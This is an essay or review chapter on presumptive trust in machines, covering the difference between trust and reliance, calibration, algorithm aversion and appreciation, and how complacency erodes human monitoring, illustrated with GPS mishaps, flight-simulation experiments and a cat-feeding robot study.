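# Presumptive trust in automation and mindless over-reliance on machines

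## Trust, reliance and automation

Trust in automation is, roughly, how far a person expects a machine to succeed at a task it does for them. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have asked since at least the 1970s whether trust guides how people deal with machines as it guides how they deal with each other. Philosophers, roboticists and researchers on AI assistants have since taken up the question. The practical worry is that some people keep following equipment after it has failed, while others reject equipment that would have helped them.

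In February 2026, an Amazon delivery driver trying to reach Foulness Island, off the coast of Essex in England, followed a GPS route onto the Broomway, a six-mile footpath across tidal mudflats where many people have drowned. The van got stuck, but the driver got out safely. AccuWeather's *Amazon delivery van gets stuck after following GPS onto ‘dangerous’ mudflats*, which carries CNN's report, describes a van that "trusted its directions a little too much". The coastguard knew that the driver had followed the route, but not how much the driver trusted it. The driver may have trusted it completely, or may have doubted it and followed it anyway to make the delivery.

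### Attitude and behaviour

Reliance is acting on what a machine does or says, such as following a route suggested by satellite navigation. Trust is an attitude that may or may not motivate it. The engineers Lee and See link the two in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose vocabulary researchers still use. In their model, taken from the psychology of attitudes, beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes the intention to use it or leave it alone, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot and intend to engage it, but run out of time or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A driver may also trust satellite navigation but leave it off for a five-minute trip.

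People can just as easily rely on a machine without trusting it. *Vrachtwagen zakt door fietsbrug*, a news report from the Dutch regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant, describes a lorry driver who followed his navigation system onto a cycle bridge with a 2.5-tonne load limit and went through it. He did not know the area, so he depended on the device whether or not he trusted it. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of apps that people keep using although they know the company may sell their data.

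In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) found the same split between trust and reliance among eight computer-science graduate students. They interviewed each student for about an hour as the student compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students doubted the AI but used it anyway, because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them for asking. One thought it "terrible at math" but still called it the only option when stuck at two in the morning. The students considered teaching assistants competent but avoided them for fear of embarrassment. Eight people's accounts of their own habits cannot show how common this is, and they are weak support for the researchers' description of the split as systematic. The interviews do show that a person can rely heavily on a machine despite having a low opinion of it.

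Questionnaires measure trust but are a poor guide to reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that trust scores do not show whether people accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers also cannot safely infer trust from behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that a chat record shows what users typed next but reveals little about their private beliefs or later decisions.

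### Uncertainty and vulnerability

Researchers on robots and AI still quote Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's ..." when the individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. "Agent" here covers both people and any automation that acts on the world for someone, so an autopilot counts as an agent even without a mind.

Uncertainty means that the person cannot fully know what the machine will do or whether it will be right. A driver who could see the whole road to Foulness Island would not need to trust a route. Users of complicated equipment face this uncertainty all the time because they cannot work through everything the equipment is doing, so trust takes the place of the understanding they lack.

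Vulnerability means that the person has something to lose if the machine fails. Lee and See take this condition from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See leave willingness out of their own definition because it is an intention to act, and a tired or overloaded operator may form that intention for reasons unrelated to trust. If trust included the intention, researchers could not separate the effect of trust from the effects of workload or of the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

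The vulnerability condition also matters when interpreting laboratory studies. A volunteer who loses nothing by following a wrong cue on a screen is barely vulnerable, so their behaviour is doubtful evidence about trust in Lee and See's sense. Experiments with real or believable stakes therefore deserve more weight.

Trust can also have different grounds. Lee and See sort them into performance (what the machine does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A driver may trust a navigation system because it has given a hundred good routes, or on the first day because it was built to navigate.

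### Too much and too little

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's reliability. Suppose a navigation system picks a usable road 99 times in 100. A driver who expects roughly that success rate has calibrated trust. A driver who thinks the system never errs has overtrust, which is more trust than its reliability warrants. One who expects it to fail much more often than it does has what Lee and See call distrust.

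Good calibration on average is not enough. The driver in Essex could have judged satellite navigation accurately in general and still have ended up on the mud. Lee and See add two further measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. If the same system is right only 80 times in 100 on tidal coasts, and the driver's expectation drops only from 99 to 98, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is matched to particular functions and moments. A driver might trust the map but not the arrival time, or trust the map less after a storm.

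Those terms describe attitudes. The standard pair of terms for behaviour, misuse and disuse, comes from the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley, who in 1997 described how people go wrong in using automation. Misuse, which doesn't imply malice, is relying on automation too much. It can lead to biased decisions and to failures of monitoring (checking the machine's performance, or independent evidence, to catch errors). Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would help. Parasuraman and Riley also use "abuse" for cases where managers and designers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people left running it, which may lead to misuse and disuse.

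Lee and See's review gives examples of both too much trust in automation and too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 failed to take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system steer them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit of automation.

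Disuse of automation is often a reasonable response to false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm always catches it but also sounds on 1 per cent of healthy flights, crews will hear about ten false alarms for every real one. Crews that start to ignore the alarm because it is usually wrong will also miss the real fault.

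Misuse does not always come from overtrust. The students using their AI at two in the morning could misuse it even while doubting it. Lee and See's diagram of calibration, however, shows overtrust leading to misuse.

Researchers who study AI advice now mostly use "over-reliance" for what Parasuraman and Riley called "misuse". Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions are easy to apply in an experiment, where the experimenter knows the answers, but they can make over-reliance a matter of luck. A driver who follows a machine's directions onto an unfamiliar tidal track without checking a map has relied on it too much, even if the track holds the van. It is more useful to define over-reliance broadly, as acting on a machine's output when checking or refusing it would have been better.

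### Automation, robots and AI agents

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. Both a dishwasher and an autopilot holding altitude meet this definition. Devitt distinguishes automated systems, which pursue goals fixed in advance and behave largely predictably, from autonomous systems, which learn and adapt and so become harder to predict over time.

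A body that moves and acts in the same space as people sets robots apart, but robots vary in how much they do for themselves. A robotic arm on an assembly line may repeat one motion for years, and even a lifelike robot may depend on human operators. Devitt recalls that teams of people controlled the machines' actions in a rescue-robot contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and that nearly all of the first entrants fell over or could not finish tasks that are simple for humans. An observer could easily have credited the robot with decisions that an operator was making. The phrase "embodied agent" therefore refers to a physically present machine that people take to act on goals of its own, whether or not it has any.

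AI assistants such as ChatGPT take on a far wider range of work than an autopilot does, from arithmetic to medical questions, and may be good at one task and bad at the next. With an AI agent, the user sets a goal and the software chooses the steps, perhaps searching files, writing a program and running it. This range and independence make it harder for users to calibrate their trust. If an autopilot has landed well a hundred times, that is fair evidence about its next landing in similar weather. An agent's record of writing good summaries is weaker evidence about what it will do when it starts deleting files, since the user may never have seen it do anything similar.

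### Trust or mere reliance?

Some philosophers would object to most of the vocabulary used so far. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports broad consensus that people rely on artifacts as much as on other people, but no such consensus that people trust artifacts. Devitt gives the stock example of a shelf. We rely on it to hold books, but it is questionable whether we trust it, since it has no attitude to the books and cannot apologise if it collapses.

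On the traditional view, trust is reliance plus something that only makes sense between agents, such as an expectation of goodwill or a belief that the other party has made a commitment. The usual test is whether the other party could betray you. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) present the sociological version of this view, on which a robot can disappoint its user by malfunctioning but cannot betray anyone, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. On this view a robot cannot enter a mutual commitment either, so a sociologist could conclude that roboticists who say they study trust are studying something else. Wacquez and colleagues go on to propose a broader notion of trust as an unreflective way of engaging with one's surroundings, including machines.

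Devitt looks for a solution in the management literature, which divides trust into competence (skills, reliability, experience) and integrity (motives, honesty, character). Competence applies easily to machines, but integrity does not, and she suggests that it may belong to the engineers and companies behind the system. A passenger could then trust a self-driving car to brake and trust its maker to be honest about when it will not. This seems right, but a traditional philosopher could still reply that the passenger trusts the maker and merely relies on the car.

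Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the dispute as partly a choice about which concept would serve people best. People already say that they trust Google Maps and do not trust the robot vacuum cleaner, and several philosophers have developed accounts of trust that fit this usage. For C. Thi Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it with an unquestioning attitude, without stopping to think about whether it will do what is expected. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò describe a simple form of trust as relying on something without seeking further information about what it can do. These accounts apply to ropes and algorithms as well as to friends.

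In a familiar example, the people of Königsberg rely on Immanuel Kant's punctual daily walk but do not trust him, because he has promised them nothing. On Nguyen's account, they do trust him once they stop checking. Viehoff argues that the essential ingredient of betrayal is the sudden reversal of an expectation, and that a violinist whose bow fails in mid-concert feels something stronger than disappointment.

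Viehoff finds no concept of trust clearly better than the others, so long as people know which one they are using. In practice they may not, and critics fear that talk of trustworthy AI will lead people to expect goodwill from software and forget that a company is responsible for it. He replies that anyone who denies that machines can be objects of trust also gives up distrusting them, and can only decline to use them. He thinks distrust is too valuable to lose when large companies supply technology that people can hardly avoid, but he concedes that weighing this against the critics' concern is partly an empirical matter. Lee and See define distrust as a calibration error, but Viehoff uses the word for a readiness to keep questioning and watching a machine, which may be fully justified.

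Trust here has Lee and See's meaning, an attitude of expecting a machine to help under uncertainty and vulnerability. It does not imply that the machine has goodwill or could betray anyone. One reason for using this sense is that it is closest to what the experiments measure. Another is that it separates the attitude from the behaviour, so a pilot can trust the autopilot and still watch the altimeter. If trusting a machine simply meant relying on it without checking, it would be true by definition that people who trust machines do not monitor them, and no experiment could test the claim.

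One testable claim is that presumptive trust, the trust people give a machine by default before they have evidence of how that machine performs, leads them to stop monitoring it for mistakes. Another is that people who treat a robot as an embodied agent, rather than as a piece of automation, are better at following it when it is likely to be right and holding back when it is not.

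## Presumptive trust: trust given before evidence

People give presumptive trust by default, whereas earned trust is based on a particular machine's observed performance at a particular task. A hospital porter who steps into the staff lift on his first day has only presumptive trust in it. After a year of daily rides, his trust is also based on how the lift has performed.

The distinction is about the grounds of trust, not its strength or whether the machine deserves it. Presumptive trust need not be blind. The porter has ridden in other lifts and knows that somebody inspects them, which gives him good reason to expect a safe ride. But that reason applies to lifts in general, and he has no record of this one.

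Long use doesn't replace all presumptive trust with trust based on evidence. A year of uneventful rides gives the porter evidence that the motor and doors work, but not that the emergency brake does, because he has never seen it operate. If he trusts the brake, that trust is still presumptive.

Second-hand evidence can also support earned trust, as when the porter reads a colleague's log of every breakdown for a year. A certificate on the wall is a harder case, because it shows that the lift passed some test but not what the test was or how narrowly it passed. Trust based on the certificate is mostly trust in the inspector, so it counts here as presumptive.

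### A phrase borrowed from organisations

Researchers on organisations already use the term "presumptive trust" for trust between people. In *Repairing and enhancing trust* (2010), Roderick Kramer, a social psychologist at Stanford, and Roy Lewicki ask what sustains presumptive trust among an organisation's members. In *Creating more trusting and trustworthy organizations* (2014), Kramer describes it as trust that people take for granted. An employee of a large firm cannot know everyone whose work she depends on, but she may still expect good conduct from them because they belong to the same firm, hold a known role, follow known rules or answer to leaders she believes in.

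In 1996 the sociologists Fine and Holyfield described a Minnesota club of amateur mushroom hunters, whose members can, in rare cases, die from eating a mushroom that another member wrongly declared safe. Kramer thinks trust works best when people barely notice it, but he warns that too much presumptive trust is dangerous where mistakes can have serious consequences. In *Rethinking Trust* (2009) he had already argued that people often trust too readily, partly because they rely on simple cues, such as appearance, that are easy to fake.

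Kramer's four grounds have rough counterparts for machines. A machine has a function instead of a role, technical standards instead of house rules, and a maker instead of a leader. People may also trust a machine because they see it as a member of the team. Atkinson and Clark (2013), in *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust*, report informal interviews about Robonaut, NASA's robotic assistant for astronauts. The astronauts named safety and predictability as the keys to their trust. The developers said that dressing the robot in a spacesuit finally turned the astronauts' distrust into trust, although a spacesuit is no evidence that a robot will behave safely. This is the developers' recollection, and nobody tested whether the suit made the difference.

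Unlike a machine, a new colleague may live up to trust they have not yet earned. Malle, Fischer and colleagues argue in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* that children's abilities grow when adults expect slightly too much of them, but that nothing similar yet happens with robots.

"Presumptive trust" is not a standard term in research on automation. The closest is "initial trust", which *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) defines as trust before any experience with a system. Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes a similar distinction from Hoff and Bashir's review of more than a hundred studies, between the "initial learned trust" that people bring to a system and the "dynamic learned trust" they develop while using it. These terms classify trust by when it forms, whereas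 presumptive trust depends on which evidence a person has, so it can reappear years later when the machine gets a new task. Another common term, "trust propensity", refers to a person's general readiness to trust, which describes the person more than their view of any one machine.

### How long a presumption lasts

Presumptive trust can persist through many uses of a machine if each experience changes it only slightly. In 1970 Boyle and Bonacich proposed, for games between people, that each experience moves an expectation towards what actually happened, in proportion to the gap between the two. Suppose the same rule applies to a user who expects a machine to succeed every time, when it really succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If each use closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average, the user expects a success rate of about 70.4 per cent after 40 uses, and the presumption has almost disappeared.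 If each use closes only a fiftieth of the gap, the user still expects about 83 per cent after 40 uses.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) offers some evidence that presumptions last. Participants worked through 40 trials with automation whose reliability differed between groups. Those with more reliable automation trusted it more at the end, but at any given level of reliability, so did people with a higher propensity to trust. If their trust had come to depend on performance alone, propensity should have made no difference. Reliability was the clearer predictor, with an estimated effect 4.9 times its standard error, against 2.7 times for propensity. Part of the propensity effect could come from how people fill in questionnaires, since someone who gives generous ratings will score high on both propensity and trust.

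### Why people expect machines to work

One source of presumptive trust is the belief that machines hardly ever make mistakes. Psychologists call this the perfect automation schema, where a schema is a ready-made set of beliefs about a kind of thing. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, but this overtrust erodes quickly with any error. They also see automation as less variable than humans.

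Much of the evidence goes back to experiments that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2002 and 2003. Students used an automated aid to help them decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain. They initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might go wrong. In the 2002 experiments, students said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but they were more likely to ignore good help from the automated aid.

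These experiments are stronger evidence that the students initially trusted the aid highly than that they believed it was perfect. A student can call an aid reliable and still expect it to miss a soldier occasionally. The evidence is also weaker because the students had little to lose by misjudging a slide.

People may also trust machines because they think of them as objective. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls this the "machine heuristic", the rule of thumb that whatever a machine does must be accurate and unbiased. In the interview *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Atkinson, who studies trust in these systems, says that people assume machines have no free will because they believe machines are just programmed. This assumption might explain the heuristic, since something without a will has no motive to favour or harm anyone.

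That inference is right about motives, but a machine without motives can still be inaccurate or unfair. It can reproduce the prejudices in the records its developers used to build it. A commentary in Worldcrunch cites recruitment, policing and credit scoring as areas where algorithms have reflected and reinforced bias.

A third source is trust in whoever supplies the machine. Nickel observes that people who use cars, bridges and heart monitors presume that engineers they have never met designed these things with care. He suggests finding out whom people trusted by looking at whom they blame after a failure. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers, people largely blamed the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and public confidence in the engineering profession suffered. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, people distrusted the company and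 government regulators as well as, or instead of, engineers. Nickel attributes this change to governments, large firms and auditors having since taken over much of the responsibility for technological risk.

De Laat (2016), in *Trusting the (ro)botic other*, applies the idea to robots inside institutions. People who trust a hospital assume that it has tested its robots, and so they treat the robots as trustworthy too. De Laat calls such settings "zones of trust". This presumption is justified only if the robots were tested well, which visitors can't see for themselves. The hospital may have relied on the manufacturer's tests, and the manufacturer may have tested the robot in empty corridors. Test results can also mislead, as in the Volkswagen case, where the company programmed its cars to behave differently during the test.

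Finally, much presumptive trust is habit. In 2006, the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker described "default trust", an unreflective expectation that people in familiar surroundings will behave acceptably. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani applied her idea to artificial agents in 2011. Nickel recalls Annette Baier's earlier comparison of trust to air, which we notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted.

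Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which starts from lived experience, argue that trust is usually there before any decision, as part of the social relations in which people already live. This differs from the more familiar view that individuals assess the other party and then decide whether to trust. Phenomenologists even object to the formula "trust unless there is a reason not to", because it still describes someone choosing.

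This fits the porter, who probably walks into the lift while talking to a colleague, without deciding anything. It also creates a problem for researchers, because asking him how far he trusts the lift makes him form a judgement he may not have had a moment earlier. The view explains less convincingly where trust in machines comes from, since a lift is not a member of the porter's community. Perhaps the relevant social relations are with the people who build and maintain the lift, in which case habit and institutional trust are hard to separate.

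### The gap between expectations and abilities

People have additional reasons to presume too much about robots. Malle and colleagues argue that people infer a robot's abilities from surface features that would be good evidence in a human. A person who follows your gaze to an object has probably understood which object you mean, but a robot can do the same with a simple algorithm and no understanding.

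People also infer one skill from another. A robot that greets someone with "Hi, how are you?" may be unable to process any reply, and one that tutors a child may be unable to recognise that the child is choking on a toy. In each case, any adult with the first skill would also have the second, so it's natural to assume that the robot does too. Language models have since made many machines much better at conversation, which gives people more occasions to make the same inference.

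Atkinson tells of a driver who set the cruise control in his motorhome on a long, straight road and went into the back to make a sandwich. Cruise control keeps the speed steady but doesn't steer. Atkinson calls the story real but gives no source, and versions of it have circulated for years as an urban legend. It still illustrates presumptive trust, because the driver presumed that a machine that could control his speed could also do the rest of the driving.

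Some of the gap comes from what people hear and see about robots beforehand. Malle and colleagues blame films and news reports that exaggerate what robots can do, and companies that oversell them. They also criticise their own field's "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is acting by itself. Researchers do not always explain the trick thoroughly afterwards, so some participants may leave overestimating what robots can do.

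Telling people the truth about a robot may not prevent overtrust. Few users read the manual, and Malle and colleagues cite a study in which children who had seen a demonstration of a robot's mechanical nature still treated it as socially as other children did. That result is weaker evidence of overtrust than it looks, because people can greet a robot or chat with it without any false belief about its competence. Malle and colleagues accept that people sometimes knowingly play along or are just being polite. Another study they mention is stronger evidence, because people took a risk based on a robot's apparent job. They were willing to unlock the door of a university dormitory for a talking robot that seemed to be delivering food.

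### When the presumption is reasonable

People could not get through an ordinary day without presuming that some machines work. The presumption is most reasonable when someone competent has tested the machine, conditions resemble those of the test, and a failure would show in time for the user to respond.

Presumptive trust in a calculator is easily justified. Someone takes a new one out of its packet, enters 347 × 29 and writes down 10,063. Their trust is presumptive because they haven't seen how this one performs. But manufacturers have been making calculators for decades, and multiplication works the same way everywhere. A serious error would also stand out, because the answer should be close to 350 × 30, which is 10,500. Most wrong answers will come from pressing the wrong key, which trusting the calculator does not prevent.

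The porter can reasonably presume that the lift is safe only where someone maintains it. Passengers would notice a stuck door but not a worn brake, so he depends on inspectors to check the parts he cannot see. His presumption is reasonable in a hospital but not in a half-abandoned building, although the lift may look the same and he may step into it just as readily.

Suppose the hospital installs software that marks suspicious shadows on chest scans. On the first morning, a radiologist who has never used it may presume that it works because a regulator approved it and her employer bought it. The approval is some evidence, but the developers may have tested the software on a different make of scanner or on younger patients. Doctors might not discover a missed tumour for months, since the software would leave the scan unmarked, as it would for a healthy lung. The hospital could replace much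 of the presumption with earned trust by first running the software on old scans for which doctors already know the outcome.

A chatbot is the hardest case, because a user can have a great deal of experience with it and still be trusting it without evidence. Someone who has had fifty good recipes from a chatbot has reason to trust its recipes, but no evidence of how well it can judge whether two medicines are safe together. Its answer about the medicines will probably sound as confident as the recipes did, so nothing in the tone will alert the user to this gap. The company may also have replaced the underlying model since the last recipe, in which case some of the user's experience is with a different system. Presumptive trust is reasonable for a recipe, because the cook will notice a tablespoon of salt in the custard, but not for the medicines, because the first sign of an error may be the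 harm it causes.

### People who presume the opposite

One objection to the claim that people presume machines are trustworthy is that many do not. Some distrust machines from the start, and others abandon a good machine after one mistake.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the second pattern algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people could bet a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, such as predictions of how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model at work were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster, because they had also seen it make errors.

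Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported something close to the opposite in 2019, which they called algorithm appreciation. When people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, for example, they relied more on advice they believed came from an algorithm than on advice they believed came from other people. The preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experts, who were less accurate because they discounted the advice.

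The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different moments. Logg and colleagues studied how people treat an algorithm whose mistakes they have not seen, whereas the aversion in the 2015 experiments appeared after people had watched the algorithm err. Together with the camouflaged-soldier experiments, these findings suggest that many people presume machines are nearly perfect and abruptly lose that trust after seeing them err.

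*The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* describes a later experiment by Mishler and Chen that found similar drops in trust. The 122 participants trusted a driving system less when it malfunctioned and also when it asked the driver to take over. Such a request can be the right response from a safe system at the limit of its abilities, but someone who expected no limits may still count it as a failure.

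Boyle and Bonacich's rule explains part of this. If a success scores 100 and a failure 0, and each experience moves trust a tenth of the way towards its score, one failure takes a believer from 100 to 90 and a sceptic from 60 to 54. The believer loses more trust but still trusts the machine far more than the sceptic does, so the rule cannot explain why people abandon a machine that is better than the alternative.

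Presumptive trust in a machine may be brittle because people believe that machines do not vary. When a colleague makes a slip, we can blame a bad night's sleep and expect better tomorrow, but a program that gets something wrong once looks certain to get it wrong again. This reasoning is sound for a calculator, which should be discarded if it gives a wrong product, but not for a forecasting model. Every forecaster makes some errors, so the sensible question is whether the model makes fewer than its rivals. An accurate warning before first use ("wrong about one time in ten") should make the trust less brittle, because the first error would not be a surprise.

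Brittleness is only half an answer to the objection, because it applies to people who start out trusting. Others start out distrusting the machine. The Worldcrunch commentary uses the term "learned distrust" for one form of this, in which people whom institutions or data systems have repeatedly let down become wary of the next system, and it describes this caution as reasonable. Like presumptive trust, this distrust comes before any evidence about the new system and can be just as wrong about it. The presumption in favour of machines is therefore common but not universal, and it varies with the person and the task. In 2014 Atkinson judged that excessive trust was a bigger problem than mistrust in many potential applications, but he offered this as an expert's impression, without figures.

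Presumptive trust can be harmful even though it is brittle, because an error can destroy it only if somebody notices the error. A driver notices a wrong turn into a dead end, but a radiologist does not notice the tumour that her software missed. Presumptive trust is therefore likely to last longest where errors stay hidden, which is also where it is least justified.

### What people expect of AI

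Recent surveys do not show that the public expects AI to be perfect. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covering 47 countries, 46 per cent of respondents said they were willing to trust AI systems. Many of them already used AI, so their answers reflect experience as well as presumption. The question was also so broad that one respondent might have had a translation program in mind and another a system that decides who gets a loan.

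General attitudes may reveal little about what people do with a particular system. In *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, Atkinson (2015) found that when people were asked, without any specific context, which qualities mattered for trusting an autonomous system, their answers poorly predicted their later choices about delegating to one. The qualities that mattered varied with personality and with the situation, including the kind of risk involved. His survey used hypothetical scenarios, so everyday behaviour could differ from stated views even more.

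Someone can therefore tell a pollster that AI can't be trusted and, an hour later, accept an AI-written summary in their search results. To measure presumptive trust in an AI system, researchers would need to ask people, before they first use it, how many answers in a hundred they expect it to get right on a specific task. They could then compare that number with the system's actual score.

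## How presumptive trust ends monitoring

People who presume a machine works have less reason to watch it, and if they don't watch it, they see few of its mistakes. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. Researchers took the term from aviation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes a manual NASA used to classify incident reports, which defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

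Under NASA's definition, a pilot is complacent only if an unjustified assumption caused the lapse. Under the broader definition, a pilot who checks the instruments too rarely is complacent whether she does so because she trusts the autopilot, is tired or is busy with the radio. The broader definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether trust caused the lapse.

### The monitoring loop

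Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey published an influential model of complacency in 2010. In their model, a person's inclination to monitor less depends on the machine, the task, and the person's own attitudes and condition. That inclination draws attention away from the readings that would reveal a fault. If nothing visibly goes wrong, the person learns that looking away was safe, and the inclination grows. An obvious failure reduces it.

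Suppose a firm installs software that reads invoices and enters the amounts. The clerk in charge expects it to work and has calls to answer, so she sees little reason to check each amount against its invoice. After a few weeks she opens an invoice only when an amount looks odd. One day the software reads 1,350 as 1,850, which does not look odd, and she approves the payment. The supplier would have complained about an underpayment but does not report the overpayment, so the clerk still believes that the software has never made a mistake.

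She believes this because she counts every unchecked invoice as a success. Under Boyle and Bonacich's rule, each experience moves an expectation part of the way towards what happened, so these apparent successes can quickly inflate her trust. Suppose the clerk starts out expecting the software to get 90 per cent of invoices right, and each apparent success closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 100. After 20 unchecked invoices she expects 98.8 per cent, whatever the software's real success rate. Her trust now looks earned because she has used the software for weeks, but she has hardly any evidence of how well it reads invoices.

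Trust is not the only reason people miss failures. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching for rare events. She cited wartime and post-war research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour without missing things. Designers automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, and then ask the same operator to watch for the automation's failures. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge did not think that making operators keep a log would solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

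If the difficulty is sustaining attention, as Bainbridge argued, people should monitor badly even when watching is their only task. If they instead look away because checking seems less worthwhile than other work, as in the monitoring loop, they should do worst when they have other work to do.

### What a check is worth

A wrong presumption about how often a machine errs can make it seem sensible never to check it. Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs $1, a missed error costs $200, and a check catches 90 per cent of errors. If the machine errs in a fraction p of cases, a check saves an average of 0.9 × $200 × p, or $180p. Checking is therefore worthwhile when p is above 1/180, or about 0.56 per cent.

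A user who presumes an error rate of 0.1 per cent expects a check to save only 0.18, less than the 1 it takes, so she never checks. If the true rate is 2 per cent, she loses an average of 4.0 on each unchecked case. Checking every case would reduce the average loss to 1.4, with 1 for the check and 0.4 for the errors it misses.

Her reasoning is sound, but she has never tested the error rate she presumes. If the chance that a case contains an error and her check catches it is 0.018, she would find at least one error in a hundred checks with probability 1 − (1 − 0.018)<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.84. If the error rate really were 0.1 per cent, that probability would be only about 0.09. Finding an error would therefore be good evidence that the rate is higher than she presumed.

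If she was right about the machine, the hundred checks waste about 82 units. If she was wrong, she loses 2.6 units more on each unchecked case than on a checked one, which adds up to the same amount after 32 cases. Unless she has strong grounds for the 0.1 per cent figure, the trial is worthwhile for a machine that she will use thousands of times, but not for one that she will use twice.

The example also assumes that missed errors stay hidden. If she learned of each one the next day, she would have about an even chance of learning of the first one within 35 cases. She could then start checking.

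### Steady and unsteady automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In one version, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions. The automation missed some, and participants were supposed to catch those themselves. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

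The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation caught 14 of them at high reliability, leaving two for the participant, and nine at low reliability, leaving seven. When a participant pressed the right key, the gauge returned to normal at once. If the participant didn't respond, the malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds, so participants could miss many without finding out.

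After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were detecting 33 per cent of its failures, while people whose automation varied in reliability were detecting 82 per cent, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant-reliability group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group.

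The researchers had expected this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. Within the constant-reliability group, it made no significant difference whether the automation missed two malfunctions or seven. If participants had been learning from the automation's performance, those with the worse version should have watched it more closely. People may therefore keep presuming that a machine is reliable as long as it behaves consistently, even if it consistently performs badly. However, the subgroups were so small that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

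When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This favours the monitoring loop over a simple limit on attention as an explanation. It does not refute Bainbridge, because these failures came several times in ten minutes and she was concerned with failures that may not come for months.

The experiments do not establish that trust was the cause. The researchers varied the automation's reliability, which could have affected attention directly, for instance because a machine that keeps changing is more noticeable. They also told both groups to focus on the manual tasks while supervising the automation. That instruction cannot explain the difference between the groups, but it may have lowered detection in both. Participants also lost nothing by missing a fault on the screen.

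### The cat and the feeding robot

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, tracked people's trust in a robot and whether they checked on it. They asked 110 people, mainly students or people with an academic background, to imagine going on a 28-day safari while the robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip with interesting pictures and a dull car journey to a village, where they could find out whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it had not. The robot worked for three weeks and then failed on three consecutive days. Participants who chose the jungle on all three days lost the cat.

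On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust rose from 5.0 before the safari to 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three. Over those three weeks, checks fell from 3.2 to 2.3 a week. Eventually, 58 per cent of participants lost the cat. After the failures, average trust dropped to 3.4.

Participants saw the result of a feeding only on days when they checked, so their trust rating of 7.8 was based on an average of about eight observed feedings. This is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed at random on one day in ten would still pass all eight checks 43 per cent of the time.

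Before the safari, Ullrich and colleagues had shown some participants a video of the robot preparing food successfully and others a video of it failing. Those who saw it succeed began with an average trust of 6.5, and the others with 3.5. A week later the averages were 7.6 and 6.8, so a few uneventful days had almost erased the effect of seeing the robot fail. The researchers also showed participants either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews, which made a small difference to trust at the start and none after a week.

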